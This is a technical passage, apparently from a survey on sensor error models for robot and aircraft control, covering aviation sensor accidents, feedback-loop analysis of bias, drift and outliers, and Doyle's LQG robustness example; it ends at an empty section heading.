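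A camera can also fail to deliver an image. Some driver software then fills the frame with zeros, and the controller receives a black picture. Jiang (2026), in *Median Temporal Ensembling*, tested this fault on a policy that controls a robot arm handling a can. When two of every seven images the policy used were black, its success rate fell from 100% to 51%. A single outdated image, motion blur, a partly covered view and a temporarily frozen camera each lowered it by at most 8 percentage points. These figures come from a single policy and task, but they suggest that the software's response to a missing image can matter more than the loss itself. A black image lacks the useful information that a slightly outdated one still contains, and unless the driver also reports the fault, it looks the same as a correct picture of a dark room.

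### Encoders

An encoder measures the angle of a shaft by counting marks as the shaft turns. With 4,096 counts per turn, one count is about 0.088°, and the encoder rounds every angle to a whole number of counts. The rounding error never exceeds half a count, or 0.044°. If the true angles are spread evenly between the marks, the standard deviation of the error is 0.088°/√12, or about 0.025°.

The same angle always gives the same rounding error. When the shaft turns quickly, the error varies from one reading to the next and can look much like white noise. But a controller that holds a robot's joint in place gets readings with a small, constant bias, because the shaft isn't moving.

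Rounding is more troublesome when a controller calculates speed from successive angles. At 1,000 readings per second, a change of one count looks like a speed of 88°/s. If the shaft is turning at 10°/s, roughly eight readings in nine show no movement and the ninth shows 88°/s. The lack of independence helps here, because the rounding errors mostly cancel over 100 readings and leave the average speed wrong by less than 0.88°/s. Independent errors with the same spread would give that average a standard deviation of about 2.8°/s.

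Some encoders only count movement from a starting position. If such an encoder misses a mark, every later angle is wrong by one count until someone resets it. The error may grow in steps if the encoder misses more marks.

### Satellite navigation

A satellite-navigation receiver calculates its position from its distances to several satellites, which it measures by timing their radio signals. In a street with tall buildings, a signal may reach the receiver only after bouncing off a wall. If the bounce adds 30 metres to the signal's path, the receiver overestimates its distance to that satellite by 30 metres. The reflected path is always longer than the direct one, so these distance errors do not average out to zero. Because the satellites move slowly across the sky, a parked car's position error can stay nearly the same for minutes.

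The two main forms of deliberate interference are jamming and spoofing. Jamming drowns out the satellites with a stronger radio signal and usually leaves the receiver with no position, which is a dropout. Spoofing imitates the satellites' signals to make the receiver calculate a false position, which can be far from the true one and still appear valid. A second receiver on the same vehicle would offer little protection, since both would pick up the same false signals.

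GPS interference is now common enough to affect routine flying. In June 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and IATA, the airlines' trade association, published a plan to deal with it, citing IATA flight data in which GPS signal losses rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024. Air traffic was also recovering from the pandemic in those years, so the figure doesn't show how much the risk to each flight increased. It also counts lost signals, so it is a poor measure of how often receivers accepted false ones.

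### Object trackers

Many robots use software to estimate an object's position from camera images rather than measuring it directly. The policy receives this estimate as its observation, so the observation contains errors from both the camera and the software.

The robot hand in *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* gets its estimates from a single camera that records both colour and depth. A tracker finds each part in the first frame and refines the estimate in every later one. The fingers often hide the parts, especially when the hand puts the cap on a marker pen, and the tracker can then lock onto the hand instead. To catch this, the system compares the estimated depth of a part's centre with the depth the camera measures there, and rejects the estimate if they disagree.

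White noise is a poor description of sensor error when parts are hidden or there are rejections. The policy moves the fingers that hide the parts, so the size of the error depends on the policy's actions. If the fingers keep a part hidden, the error can last for many frames. Each rejection also leaves the policy without a new estimate.

The depth check cannot catch every mistake. An estimate can have the correct depth at the centre but the wrong angle. The check can also miss a calibration error. If the robot's software has the camera's position wrong by two millimetres, the estimated and measured depths still agree, because both are relative to the camera, but the part is two millimetres from where the policy expects it.

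### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth twice pitched its nose down without a command from the pilots. The first movement threw people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), traces the accident to false readings of the angle of attack, roughly the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so the flight computers push the nose down when they detect a high value.

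The aircraft had three units that processed data from separate angle-of-attack sensors. The first unit began to send brief, wildly wrong values, or spikes, while the other two worked normally. The flight recorder shows the first unit's angle going from 2.1° to 50.625° and back to 2.1° in three samples one second apart. If the normal noise had a σ of 1°, the error would be more than 48σ. The unit marked the false angles as valid.

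According to the ATSB, the computers had a filter for such spikes. They normally used the average of the first two angles, and 25 times a second they compared each of the three angles with the median. If either of the first two was too far from the median, the computers stopped using both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds, so a single short spike had no effect. If an angle stayed too far from the median for more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

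At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the current average of the first two angles without comparing it with the third, so a second spike at that moment distorted the value they used. The average of the false 50.6° and the correct 2.3° is about 26°. In simulations, the manufacturer reproduced the recorded movement of the elevators, the control surfaces that tilt the nose, with a false value of 26° lasting about 0.4 seconds.

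According to the ATSB, the manufacturer knew when it designed the filter that spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight. Suppose two half-second spikes occur at random moments during a three-hour flight. The chance that they have the dangerous spacing, with the second present exactly 1.2 seconds after the first begins, is about 1 in 10,800. With 100 spikes there are 4,950 pairs, and the expected number with that spacing rises to about 0.46. The filter was a reasonable defence against rare, isolated spikes, but the faulty unit kept producing spikes until the aircraft landed.

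The simplest alternative would have been to use the median of the three angles, as the computers did for most other quantities. The designers avoided this because the first sensor was on the left side of the aircraft and the other two were close together on the right. When an aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong too. A test flight in December 1991 revealed a problem of this kind in an earlier version of the filter, and the designers added the 1.2-second hold in the redesign that followed. The resulting system was safer against correlated errors but vulnerable to repeated spikes.

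The accident also shows the limits of heavy-tailed noise as a model of outliers. A heavy-tailed distribution can produce errors this large, but a simulator that draws a new error at every step will not reproduce their pattern. The recorded spikes came in a long series and took only three values: 50.625°, 16.875° and 5.625°. The same faulty unit's groundspeed reading also drifted gradually from the true value until it reached 1,000 knots and stayed there, apart from further spikes.

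The angle-of-attack sensor itself passed every test afterwards. Many of the spikes arose in the unit's processor, which sometimes gave one quantity's value the label of another. A noise model based only on tests of the sensor would have missed those spikes.

Recordings of the complete system can also miss errors. The unit sent out the angle 16 times a second, but the flight recorder stored it only once a second, so it may have missed some spikes. A second recorder could not store angles above 45° correctly and would have logged a spike of 50.625° as 5.801°.

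### XL Airways Germany flight 888T

Fifty-one days later, an Airbus A320 crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, killing all seven people on board. The crew were checking the aircraft's systems at the end of a lease. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, from the French accident investigation bureau (BEA), reports that two of the three angle-of-attack sensors stopped moving at 32,000 feet and did not move again.

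According to Albright (2016), a pilot who reproduces the findings of the BEA's final report, the cause was a rinse three days before the flight, when workers left the aircraft's sensors uncovered. Water got into two of them and froze at cruising altitude. The sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, which were normal angles for that part of the flight, so their errors were close to zero at first. The two sensors also agreed with each other, and the monitoring system gave no warning.

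The errors grew when the crew slowed the aircraft to demonstrate its protection against stalling. An aircraft needs a larger angle of attack to stay level at low speed, but the two stuck sensors kept reporting about 4°, and the protection did not activate. The limit speeds on the pilots' displays also fell as the aircraft slowed, because the computers calculated them from the false angles. The crew waited for the protection until the aircraft was about to stall. The stall warning then sounded at roughly the correct angle, which indicates that the third sensor was still working. The crew lost control, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the first warning.

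In a 2014 incident, the flight computers discarded the only correct sensor. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes how two sensors stuck at 4.5°. This was harmless until the aircraft reached a speed at which the stall protection limit was 4.2°. The computers then lowered the nose. They disregarded the third sensor's different values because their program treated two similar values as correct. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the pilots could then fly level by holding the control stick two-thirds of the way back. The protection stopped after they switched off one of the units that supplied the false data.

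Even a rare shared cause can undo most of the benefit of a second sensor. Suppose two sensors each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If their failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that also disables the other sensor, the probability is about 1 in 10 million, a thousand times higher. According to the ATSB, the manufacturer's safety assessment for the A330 and A340 put the probability of two units giving wrong angles at once below 1 in a billion per flight hour. The crash of an A320 shows that such an assessment has to include events like careless rinsing, which can affect several healthy sensors on the same day, though it doesn't disprove that figure.

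Comparing sensors can reveal a fault only if their errors differ. Jiang proves a similar result for software that compares a policy's overlapping predictions. If a fault shifts all the predictions by the same amount, the differences between them don't change, so no check based on those differences can detect it.

Accidents cannot show how common these errors are, because investigators study the flights that end badly, while similar faults on other flights may leave no record. The unit that failed on Qantas flight 72 had probably failed in the same way on the same aircraft in 2006, but technicians found nothing wrong and returned it to service. The manufacturers told the ATSB that they would probably not hear of such a case. Three failures of this type are known in more than 128 million hours of operation, and only one affected an aircraft's flight path. An accident can also have several causes,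 which makes it hard to tell how much harm the sensor error did by itself. On flight 888T, for example, the crew had no training as test pilots and improvised the check at about 3,000 feet, although the aircraft manufacturer's manual specified 14,000 feet.

### Where white Gaussian noise fits

White Gaussian noise is often a good model of the error in a healthy, calibrated sensor over short intervals, particularly if thermal noise in the electronics is the largest source of error. The conditions under which the model holds depend on the sensor, and an engineer can check many of them with a simple recording.

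| Sensor | White Gaussian noise fits when | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope or accelerometer | The bias is known and the interval is short | Measure the bias, then see how long the Allan curve keeps a slope of −½ |
| Range finder | The beam has a clear path to a surface that reflects well | Plot a histogram of readings taken in the place of use |
| Camera | The light is steady, no pixel is full and little moves | Compare the variance of a pixel with its average brightness |
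| Encoder | Electrical noise is larger than one count | See whether the reading flickers when the shaft is still |
| Satellite navigation | The sky is open and the interval is long enough for errors to change | Record a known position for several hours |
| Object tracker | The object is in full view and the camera is well calibrated | Compare the estimates with an independent measurement |

For a gyroscope, we can calculate how short the interval has to be. Suppose the gyroscope has white noise N and stands still for T seconds before use, while the robot averages its readings and then subtracts the result as the bias. Noise in that average leaves a small bias with a standard deviation of N/√T. After another t seconds, the remaining bias typically causes a heading error of N·t/√T, and the white noise causes one of N·√t. The two are equal when t = T, so after a 100-second calibration, white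 noise is the larger source of error for the next 100 seconds. With the values used earlier, the remaining bias contributes about 0.03° in the first minute and the noise about 0.04°. Without calibration, the bias would have contributed 0.6°. The calculation assumes that the bias stays constant after calibration, which may not be true if the gyroscope is still warming up.

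## Why do errors of the same size affect a feedback loop differently?

A very simple control task is enough to show the difference. A controller has to hold a cart at position zero on a straight track. At each step it reads the position and moves the cart back by a fraction k of the reading:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + uₜ
uₜ = −k(xₜ + vₜ)

The fraction k is the gain. With k = 0.2 and a perfect sensor, the controller removes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so a cart that starts 10 cm away is within 1 cm after eleven steps. With sensor error, combining the two equations gives

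xₜ₊₁ = a xₜ − k vₜ, where a = 1 − k

The cart settles for any gain between 0 and 2. Once it has forgotten its starting point, its position depends only on past sensor errors:

xₜ = −k(vₜ₋₁ + a vₜ₋₂ + a² vₜ₋₃ + …)

For k = 0.2, the weights are 20%, 16%, 12.8% and so on, and add up to 100%. The cart's position is therefore a weighted average of past sensor errors with the sign reversed, and this averaging removes some errors but leaves others unchanged.

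All the errors compared below have a root-mean-square (RMS) size of 1 cm. RMS size is the square root of the average squared error, so a constant error of 1 cm is as large as white noise with σ = 1 cm.

### White noise and bias

With white noise, the new error vₜ is independent of the position xₜ, which depends only on earlier errors. The variances therefore add. If V is the long-run variance of the position, then

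V = a²V + k²
V = k²/(1 − a²) = k/(2 − k)

For k = 0.2, V is 0.11 and the standard deviation is 0.33 cm. The loop removes two-thirds of the error because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The shape of the error distribution doesn't affect this result, just as it doesn't affect the Kalman filter's mean squared error.

A bias of 1 cm does not cancel out. The cart stops where the sensor reads zero, at x = −1 cm, so its position error is exactly 1 cm for every gain that keeps the loop stable. This is three times the typical error under white noise, and the mean squared error is nine times as large.

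A sensor bias changes the controller's action in the same way as a change of target. With a bias of 1 cm, the action is −k(x + 1), the same as for a controller with a perfect sensor and a target cart position of −1 cm. A loop that accurately follows slow changes of target will therefore follow slow sensor errors just as accurately.

The error is exactly 1 because the cart stays wherever the controller leaves it. Other systems return to their resting point by themselves or move away from it. If the physics is xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + uₜ, a bias b leads to a final position of

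x = −kb/(k + 1 − α)

An unstable system can amplify a bias. A heated room with α = 0.9 loses a tenth of its temperature difference at each step, and a bias of 1 °C leaves it 0.67 °C from the target. A balancing robot with α = 1.2 tips further at each step unless the controller intervenes. Setting k = 0.4 makes the robot's errors shrink as fast as the cart's, but a bias of 1° then leaves it leaning by 2°.

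### Drift

Drift lies between white noise and bias. In the model from the first section, vₜ₊₁ = ρvₜ + εₜ₊₁, the constant ρ is the correlation between successive errors. The position is now correlated with the current sensor error, because the errors that moved the cart resemble the current one. Let C be the average of xₜvₜ, and keep the variance of v at 1. Multiplying the equations for xₜ₊₁ and vₜ₊₁ and averaging gives

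C = aρC − kρ, so C = −kρ/(1 − aρ)

The equation for the variance gains a term in C:

V = a²V + k² − 2akC

Solving it gives

V = k²(1 + aρ)/((1 − a²)(1 − aρ))

At ρ = 0 this is the white-noise result. For k = 0.2, the standard deviation of the position is 0.51 cm at ρ = 0.5, 0.83 cm at ρ = 0.9, 0.90 cm at ρ = 0.95 and 0.98 cm at ρ = 0.99. It tends to 1 cm, the result for a bias, as ρ tends to 1. At ρ = 0.95, an error persists for about 20 steps and the cart responds in about five, so the cart mostly follows the error as it drifts.

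An error counts as slow only relative to the controller's speed. If the controller runs ten times as often with a tenth of the gain, the cart returns to zero at about the same speed as before. White noise with σ = 1 cm on each reading then causes a position error of 0.10 cm instead of 0.33 cm, because the controller averages ten times as many independent errors in the same period. Drift that lasts equally long in seconds causes almost the same error as before, 0.89 cm compared with 0.90 cm. White noise is therefore a milder test in a simulator with shorter time steps, unless the experimenter adjusts σ.

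### Rare large errors

Now suppose the sensor is perfect in 99% of readings and is wrong by +10 cm or −10 cm, with equal probability, in the other 1%. The errors are independent, with mean zero and variance 0.01 × 10² = 1 cm², so the standard deviation of the position is again 0.33 cm.

However, each outlier moves the cart by 2 cm. The cart is still 1.6 cm from the target one step later and 1.28 cm away the step after that, so each outlier keeps it more than 1.5 cm away for two steps. The cart is therefore that far away about 2% of the time, compared with about 0.0007% under Gaussian noise, where 1.5 cm is 4.5 standard deviations.

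| Sensor error, RMS size 1 cm | RMS position error | Time beyond 0.9 cm | Time beyond 1.5 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Gaussian noise | 0.33 cm | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| Outliers of ±10 cm | 0.33 cm | about 4% | about 2% |
| Gaussian drift, ρ = 0.95 | 0.90 cm | 32% | 10% |
| Constant bias of 1 cm | 1.00 cm | 100% | 0% |

If the reward at each step is −x², outliers and Gaussian noise give the same average return. If the reward is −|x|, outliers look less harmful, because with outliers the cart is very close to the target most of the time. Its average distance from the target is at most 0.10 cm with outliers and about 0.27 cm with Gaussian noise.

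A safety limit reverses that conclusion. Suppose an episode starts at zero, lasts 100 steps and counts as a failure if the cart ever goes beyond 1.5 cm. The first outlier always causes a failure, so 63% of episodes fail, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 under Gaussian noise. A test that reports only average return may not show this difference.

The table also shows that the most harmful error depends on the limit. A bias of 1 cm keeps the cart permanently beyond 0.9 cm but never takes it beyond 1.5 cm. If an experimenter draws the bias from N(0, 1) for each episode, the settled cart stays beyond 1.5 cm in 13% of episodes and within 1.5 cm in the rest.

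Engineers in industrial quality control commonly use averages with weights that shrink like the cart's to watch for changes in a process. Course notes from Montana State University derive the variance of these averages for independent errors and describe them as generally insensitive to the assumption of normality. That is reasonable when many errors of moderate size contribute to the average. But with k = 0.2, the latest error has a weight of 20%, so a single outlier can dominate the average.

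Errors from lost readings have no fixed size to compare with noise. If the system replaces a lost reading with zero while the target is zero, the controller does nothing for one step. If the target is 10 cm, the same replacement looks like an error of −10 cm and moves the cart by 2 cm. Delay is also hard to compare with noise, because the error it causes vanishes whenever the cart stands still. At k = 0.2, the cart still settles if every reading is seven steps old, but at eight steps its oscillations keep growing.

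### Lower gains and filters

Lowering the gain spreads the weighted average over more readings. At k = 0.02, white noise causes a position error of 0.10 cm, but the bias still causes an error of 1 cm because the weights add up to one.

The lower gain has a price. If independent disturbances with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm also push the cart at each step, the variance of its position under white sensor noise is

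V = (k² + 0.01)/(k(2 − k))

The standard deviation is then 0.37 cm at k = 0.2 and 0.51 cm at k = 0.02. The best gain is about 0.095, which gives 0.32 cm. A bias of 1 cm adds exactly 1 cm² to the mean squared error at every gain, so it doesn't change the best gain, and no choice of gain can compensate for it.

A filter smooths the readings before the controller uses them. A simple one adds 90% of its previous output to 10% of the new reading. On a cart that stands still, it would reduce the standard deviation of white noise from 1 cm to 0.23 cm. But inside the loop, with k still at 0.2, it reduces the position error only from 0.33 cm to 0.32 cm. The filter makes the controller respond late, so the cart overshoots, and an initial displacement takes about four times as long to die out. It also makes the actions smoother, lowering their standard deviation from 0.21 cm to 0.05 cm, which may reduce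 wear on a motor.

An estimator that accounts for the controller's actions, such as the Kalman filter, does better. With a correction gain of 10%, the position error under white noise is 0.19 cm. With a bias of 1 cm, both the estimate and the cart's position end up off by 1 cm.

In *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020) filtered the sensor readings of a simulated walking robot that learned to recover from pushes. The sensors took 500 readings a second, and the filter weakened changes faster than about 10 cycles a second. The policy still worked when the team added zero-mean Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to the observations, which they attributed to the filter. If the noise changed at every reading, such a filter would reduce the noise's standard deviation to about a quarter of its original value. A constant error in the measured pelvis tilt would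 pass through in full, so the result is evidence of tolerance only to fast noise.

Engineers describe this selectivity by frequency. A sensor error that oscillates with a period of two steps moves the cart in the original loop by only 11% of its amplitude. With a period of 20 steps the figure is 58%, and with 100 steps it is 96%. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, write S for the response of the output to a disturbance added to it and T for its response to measurement noise. In the standard feedback loop,

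S + T = 1

at every frequency. At frequencies where the controller suppresses disturbances well, S is close to zero, so T is close to one and sensor errors pass through almost unchanged.

Dahleh and colleagues consider this conflict manageable because disturbances are usually slow and measurement noise tends to be fast, so a designer can use high gain at low frequencies and low gain at high ones. This strategy suits white noise, since most of its power lies at frequencies too high for the cart to follow. It doesn't suit drift, which occupies the same frequencies as the disturbances the controller has to correct. Dahleh and colleagues also show that no controller of this kind can reduce noise at every frequency when the system is unstable, as a balancing robot is.

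### Why integral action does not remove a sensor's bias

Integral action is the usual remedy for constant errors in control. The controller adds up the measured differences from the target and acts on the total as well as the latest reading. *Tracking, disturbances and zero offset* (Rawlings, 2022) explains that if the measured difference settled at any value other than zero, the total would grow without limit, and so would the action. The system can therefore settle only when the measured difference is zero.

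The guarantee applies to the measured difference. If the sensor reads 1 cm too high, integral action brings the reading to the target and leaves the cart 1 cm below it. Stanford University's *Integral action* expresses the guarantee as S(0) = 0, where S(0) is the response to a constant disturbance. Since S + T = 1, T(0) = 1, so a constant sensor error shifts the cart's position by its full size. The original cart loop has this property without an added integral term, because the cart's position is a running total of the actions.

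In the heated room, adding integral action can increase the effect of a bias. With α = 0.9 and k = 0.2, a steady draught that cools the room by 0.3 °C at each step leaves it 1 °C too cold without integral action. Integral action removes that error completely. But if the thermometer reads 1 °C too high and there is no draught, the room is 0.67 °C too cold without integral action and 1 °C too cold with it, because integral action brings the biased reading all the way to the target.

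### Several sensors

Averaging across sensors can remove errors that averaging over time cannot. Suppose n sensors have errors of variance σ², and let ρₛ be the correlation between the errors of any two of them at the same moment. The sum of the errors has n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, so the variance of the sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρₛσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρₛ)

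With σ = 1, four independent sensors reduce the variance from 1 to 0.25. Four correlated sensors with ρₛ = 0.5 reduce it only to 0.625, and adding more sensors cannot bring it below 0.5, the variance that two independent sensors give. For the cart with white noise, four sensors reduce the position error from 0.33 cm to 0.17 cm if they are independent and to 0.26 cm if ρₛ = 0.5.

The formula also applies to biases. If four sensors have constant biases drawn independently from N(0, 1), their average bias has a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging one sensor's readings over time would not reduce its bias. But if all four sensors share a bias, for example because they are mounted on the same crooked plate, their average has that bias too.

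Outliers behave the same way. When one of four sensors is wrong by 10 cm, the average is wrong by 2.5 cm and the cart moves 0.5 cm, well within the 1.5 cm limit. When a common fault makes all four wrong by 10 cm in the same direction, the cart moves 2 cm, as it did with one sensor.

### When can a controller discover a bias?

A controller could subtract the bias if it could estimate it. The standard method is to augment the state, which means treating the bias b as another unknown quantity alongside the position, with the rule that it stays the same:

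bₜ₊₁ = bₜ
yₜ = xₜ + bₜ + vₜ

A Kalman filter can then estimate the state x and the bias b together. Friedland (1969), in *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering*, showed that the calculation splits into two parts. The filter first estimates the state as if there were no bias. It then estimates the bias from the differences between predicted and actual readings, and uses that to correct the state estimate. The result equals the best joint estimate.

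But the method cannot recover information that the readings lack. With one sensor on the cart, a true position of 3 cm with no bias produces the same average reading as a true position of 2 cm with a bias of 1 cm. The actions do not help, because they shift the position by the same amount in both cases. The filter can therefore estimate the sum x + b to any precision without improving its initial estimate of b.

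Rawlings gives a test for this. When everything is constant, the physics and the readings must together provide as many independent equations as there are unknowns. With zero action, the cart stays where it is at any position, so the physics provides no equation for finding the position. That leaves only the reading, which provides one equation for two unknowns, x and b.

| Sensors on the cart | Unknowns | Independent equations | Can the filter find x and the biases? |
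|---|---|---|---|
| One, with a bias | 2 | 1 | No |
| One with a bias, one without | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Two, each with its own bias | 3 | 2 | No, only the difference between the biases |
| Two with the same bias | 2 | 1 | No |

A second sensor without a bias is useful even if it is much noisier. Suppose one sensor has white noise of 0.1 cm and a bias of 1 cm, and the other has white noise of 1 cm and no bias. The position error is about 1 cm with the first sensor alone and 0.33 cm with the second alone. Averaging the difference between their readings over 100 steps gives an estimate of the bias accurate to about 0.1 cm. If the controller then uses the first sensor and subtracts the estimated bias, the typical position error is about 0.11 cm. However, if the second sensor has an undetected bias of 0.3 cm, the corrected readings will have the same bias.

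Known physics can reveal a sensor's bias without a second sensor. The heated room returns to a known temperature when the heating is off, so a thermometer that settles 1 °C above that temperature must have a bias of 1 °C. Similarly, a gyroscope's bias can be measured while it is held still, because its true rate of turn is then known. But if the heater also supplies a constant, unknown amount of extra heat, a high reading could come from either that heat or the thermometer's bias. In *Setpoint tracking with actuator offset and sensor bias*, Chandrasekar and Bernstein (2007) report a similar limit for loops with one input and one output, where the usual servo arrangement cannot bring the system exactly to its target if it has both an actuator offset and a sensor bias.

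An error that changes in a recognisable way is easier to separate from the true signal. *Optimal Filtering for Crypto-Deterministic Systems with Application to Delay Systems with Unknown Initial Data* (Verriest, 2008) extends Friedland's method to errors that follow a known pattern from an unknown starting value, such as hum from the electricity supply. In a simulated example with one output, the filter tracked an oscillating error closely after about five seconds. A single sensor would also be enough to identify such an oscillation on the cart, because the cart doesn't oscillate by itself.

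Drift with ρ below 1 can also be separated from the cart's position in principle, because the drift averages to zero over time while an undisturbed cart stays where it is. But at ρ = 0.95, averaging to a given precision takes about 39 times as many readings as with white noise, and disturbances may move the cart long before that many readings have been taken.

### Where the linear analysis stops

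The results so far assume that doubling a reading doubles the action. Real motors and heaters have limits, and a limit can turn zero-mean noise into a constant error. Take a heater that keeps a tank at its target temperature. The tank loses 0.1 °C at each step, so the controller supplies 0.1 °C of heat and adjusts it by the usual rule:

uₜ = 0.1 − 0.2(xₜ + vₜ)

The heater cannot cool, so any negative action becomes zero. Without noise, the tank stays exactly at the target. With white Gaussian noise of 1 °C, a low reading adds all the heat the controller computes, but an equally high reading can only switch the heater off. This would make the average heat input too large at the target, so the tank settles about a third of a degree too warm.

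*Analyzing noise-induced tracking errors in control systems with saturation* (Lee, Ossareh and Eun, 2021) studies this effect in more general systems. Most earlier analyses were valid only if the noise changed much faster than the system, but this paper's method drops that condition. Integral action doesn't necessarily prevent the error. *Mitigating noise-induced tracking loss in PI controlled systems with saturating actuators* (2019) describes the same kind of error in controllers that combine proportional and integral action with anti-windup, a common safeguard that stops the integral term from growing while the actuator is at its limit. The paper says that filtering the noise may help but also affects stability and the response to changes of target, so it proposes an observer instead.

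Limits on movement can also make a controller safer. If the cart can move at most 0.5 cm per step, an outlier of 10 cm shifts it by 0.5 cm instead of 2 cm, and isolated outliers no longer take it beyond 1.5 cm. The limit doesn't help with a bias of 1 cm, because the controller responds to it with movements too small for the limit to affect.

Near a surface, the effect of a position error depends on its direction. A robot finger that stops 1 mm above a table exerts no force on it. If the finger tries to stop 1 mm below the surface, and the table and finger together have a stiffness of 50 newtons per millimetre, it may press with up to 50 newtons. Position errors that average to zero can therefore produce an average force that is not zero.

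The order in which errors arrive matters most when the system can fall. The cart always recovers from an outlier, but a balancing robot can tilt too far to recover. In a simple model, the tilt follows xₜ₊₁ = 1.2xₜ + uₜ, the controller has a gain of 0.4, and the motor can change the tilt by at most 0.5° per step. Beyond 2.5°, the tilt grows by more than the motor can correct, so the robot falls. If the robot is upright, one reading that is 10° too high makes the motor tilt it by 0.5° in the wrong direction, and it recovers. It also recovers from four such readings spread over 100 steps if they are far enough apart. Four in a row take the tilt through 0.5°, 1.1° and 1.82° to 2.68°, and the robot falls.

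## Does preparing for Gaussian noise protect against other errors?

A controller designed for Gaussian noise can also tolerate errors that its designer never considered. For example, one that responds weakly to white noise may also respond weakly to a small bias. But this protection isn't guaranteed, and the best-known counterexample is the LQG controller, which is optimal for a linear system with white Gaussian noise.

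### Doyle's example

The gain margin of a feedback loop is the range of factors by which its strength can be multiplied without making the loop unstable. A motor that pushes 10% harder than the designer assumed multiplies that strength by 1.1. In a linear loop with one sensor and one motor, a sensor that reads 10% too high has the same effect on stability, so the gain margin also measures tolerance to a scale error in the sensor.

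An optimal controller that measures the whole state perfectly remains stable as long as the actual gain is at least half the assumed gain. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no margin for gain error is guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state from noisy readings.

The proof is an example with a two-part state, of which the sensor measures only the first part:

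dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w
y = x₁ + v

Here w is a white Gaussian disturbance of strength W, and v is white Gaussian sensor noise of strength 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal action is −f times the sum of the two estimated states, and the filter corrects both estimates with gain d, where

f = 2 + √(4 + q)
d = 2 + √(4 + W)

Now suppose that the real system responds to the action m times as strongly as the designer assumed. The loop can be stable only if

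1 + (1 − m)df > 0, so m < 1 + 1/(df)

Since f and d are both greater than 4, a gain increase of 6.25% makes the loop unstable for any values of q and W. With q = W = 1,000, f and d are both about 33.7, and an increase of 0.1% is enough.

This weakness arises because the filter relies on an exact model of the controller's actions. If the motor is slightly stronger than modeled, every action causes an error in the estimate, and that error changes the next action. White noise does not reveal this problem because it is independent of the actions.

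Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, converted the example to time steps of 0.1 seconds, with weights of the same size. The optimal controller tolerated gains from 0.9802 to 1.0007. They then searched at random through 100,000 policies with four adjustable numbers and kept the one with the highest reward. Its penalty (the negative of the reward) was 8% higher than the optimal controller's, and it tolerated gains from 0.9626 to 1.0059. The search did not use the Kalman filter equations, so the narrow margin came from the task and its reward, and a learning algorithm that does well on them can be expected to have a similarly narrow margin.

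In this example, stronger random disturbances in training made the policy's margins narrower, which agrees with the formula, since a larger W increases d. Venkataraman and Seiler got wider margins by multiplying the policy's actions during training by a random factor, drawn uniformly from a range around 1. As they widened that range to between 0.5 and 1.5, both the margins and the cost increased.

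The second example, a simplified flexible aircraft, is stable even without a controller, but the optimal controller was guaranteed to tolerate gain changes of only about 0.9% in either direction. Random search, repeated 100 times, found policies with costs 6% to 21% above the optimum. These policies' guaranteed tolerance ranged from about 1% to nearly 40%, so policies with similar costs can differ greatly in robustness.

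Gaussian noise can improve the gain margin if the designer puts it in the right place. In Doyle's example, one disturbance pushes both parts of the state equally, which is unusual. If the designer instead assumes that the disturbance enters only where the action does, the design with q = 1 and W = 1 tolerates gains from about 0.91 to 1.08. Raising W to a million widens this range to 0.52 to 6.05. A motor that is too strong also causes an error at that point, so the fictitious disturbance resembles the real fault. Doyle had suggested adding some kind of fictitious noise to the filter's design as a promising remedy.

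### Noise as a penalty on steep responses

There is also a good argument that training with Gaussian noise should help against other errors. Suppose that a policy π learns to imitate the correct action u* for each reading y, and that the trainer adds noise v to the readings, with mean zero and variance σ². If the noise is small, the policy's response is approximately

π(y + v) ≈ π(y) + π′(y)v + ½π″(y)v²

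Subtracting u*, squaring and averaging over the noise gives, up to terms in σ²,

(π − u*)² + σ²(π′)² + σ²(π − u*)π″

The first term is the error without noise. The last term is negligible once the policy fits well, because π − u* is then close to zero on average. That leaves σ²(π′)², which penalizes steep responses. Christopher Bishop published this result for neural networks in 1995.

If a policy changes its action by 5 units for each unit of change in the reading, then with σ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.01 × 25 = 0.25. Halving the slope to 2.5 cuts the penalty to 0.0625. It also halves the response to a bias, so a bias of 0.1 would shift the action by 0.25 instead of 0.5.

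The penalty depends only on the variance of the noise, so small uniform or Laplace errors of the same variance would have the same effect as Gaussian ones. Correlation between sensor errors changes the penalty. If a policy has slopes of 5 and −5 for two sensors, independent noise adds a penalty of 50σ², while noise that shifts both sensors equally adds none because the two responses cancel. With slopes of 5 and 5, independent noise still adds 50σ², but shared noise adds 100σ². Training with independent noise therefore penalizes a policy too little if it is sensitive to a shared fault.

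Reinforcement learning usually has no correct action to imitate, but noise still makes the actions vary. If that variation lowers the return, training can favor gentler responses. A gentler response at each step doesn't always mean a smaller final error, because a bias recurs at every step. In the simple loops of the previous section, halving the heated room's gain from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the effect of a 1 °C bias from 0.67 °C to 0.5 °C. The cart settles 1 cm from its target at any stable gain. For the balancing robot, lowering the gain from 0.4 to 0.3 increases the lean caused by a 1° bias from 2° to 3°.

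### A drone with a biased position

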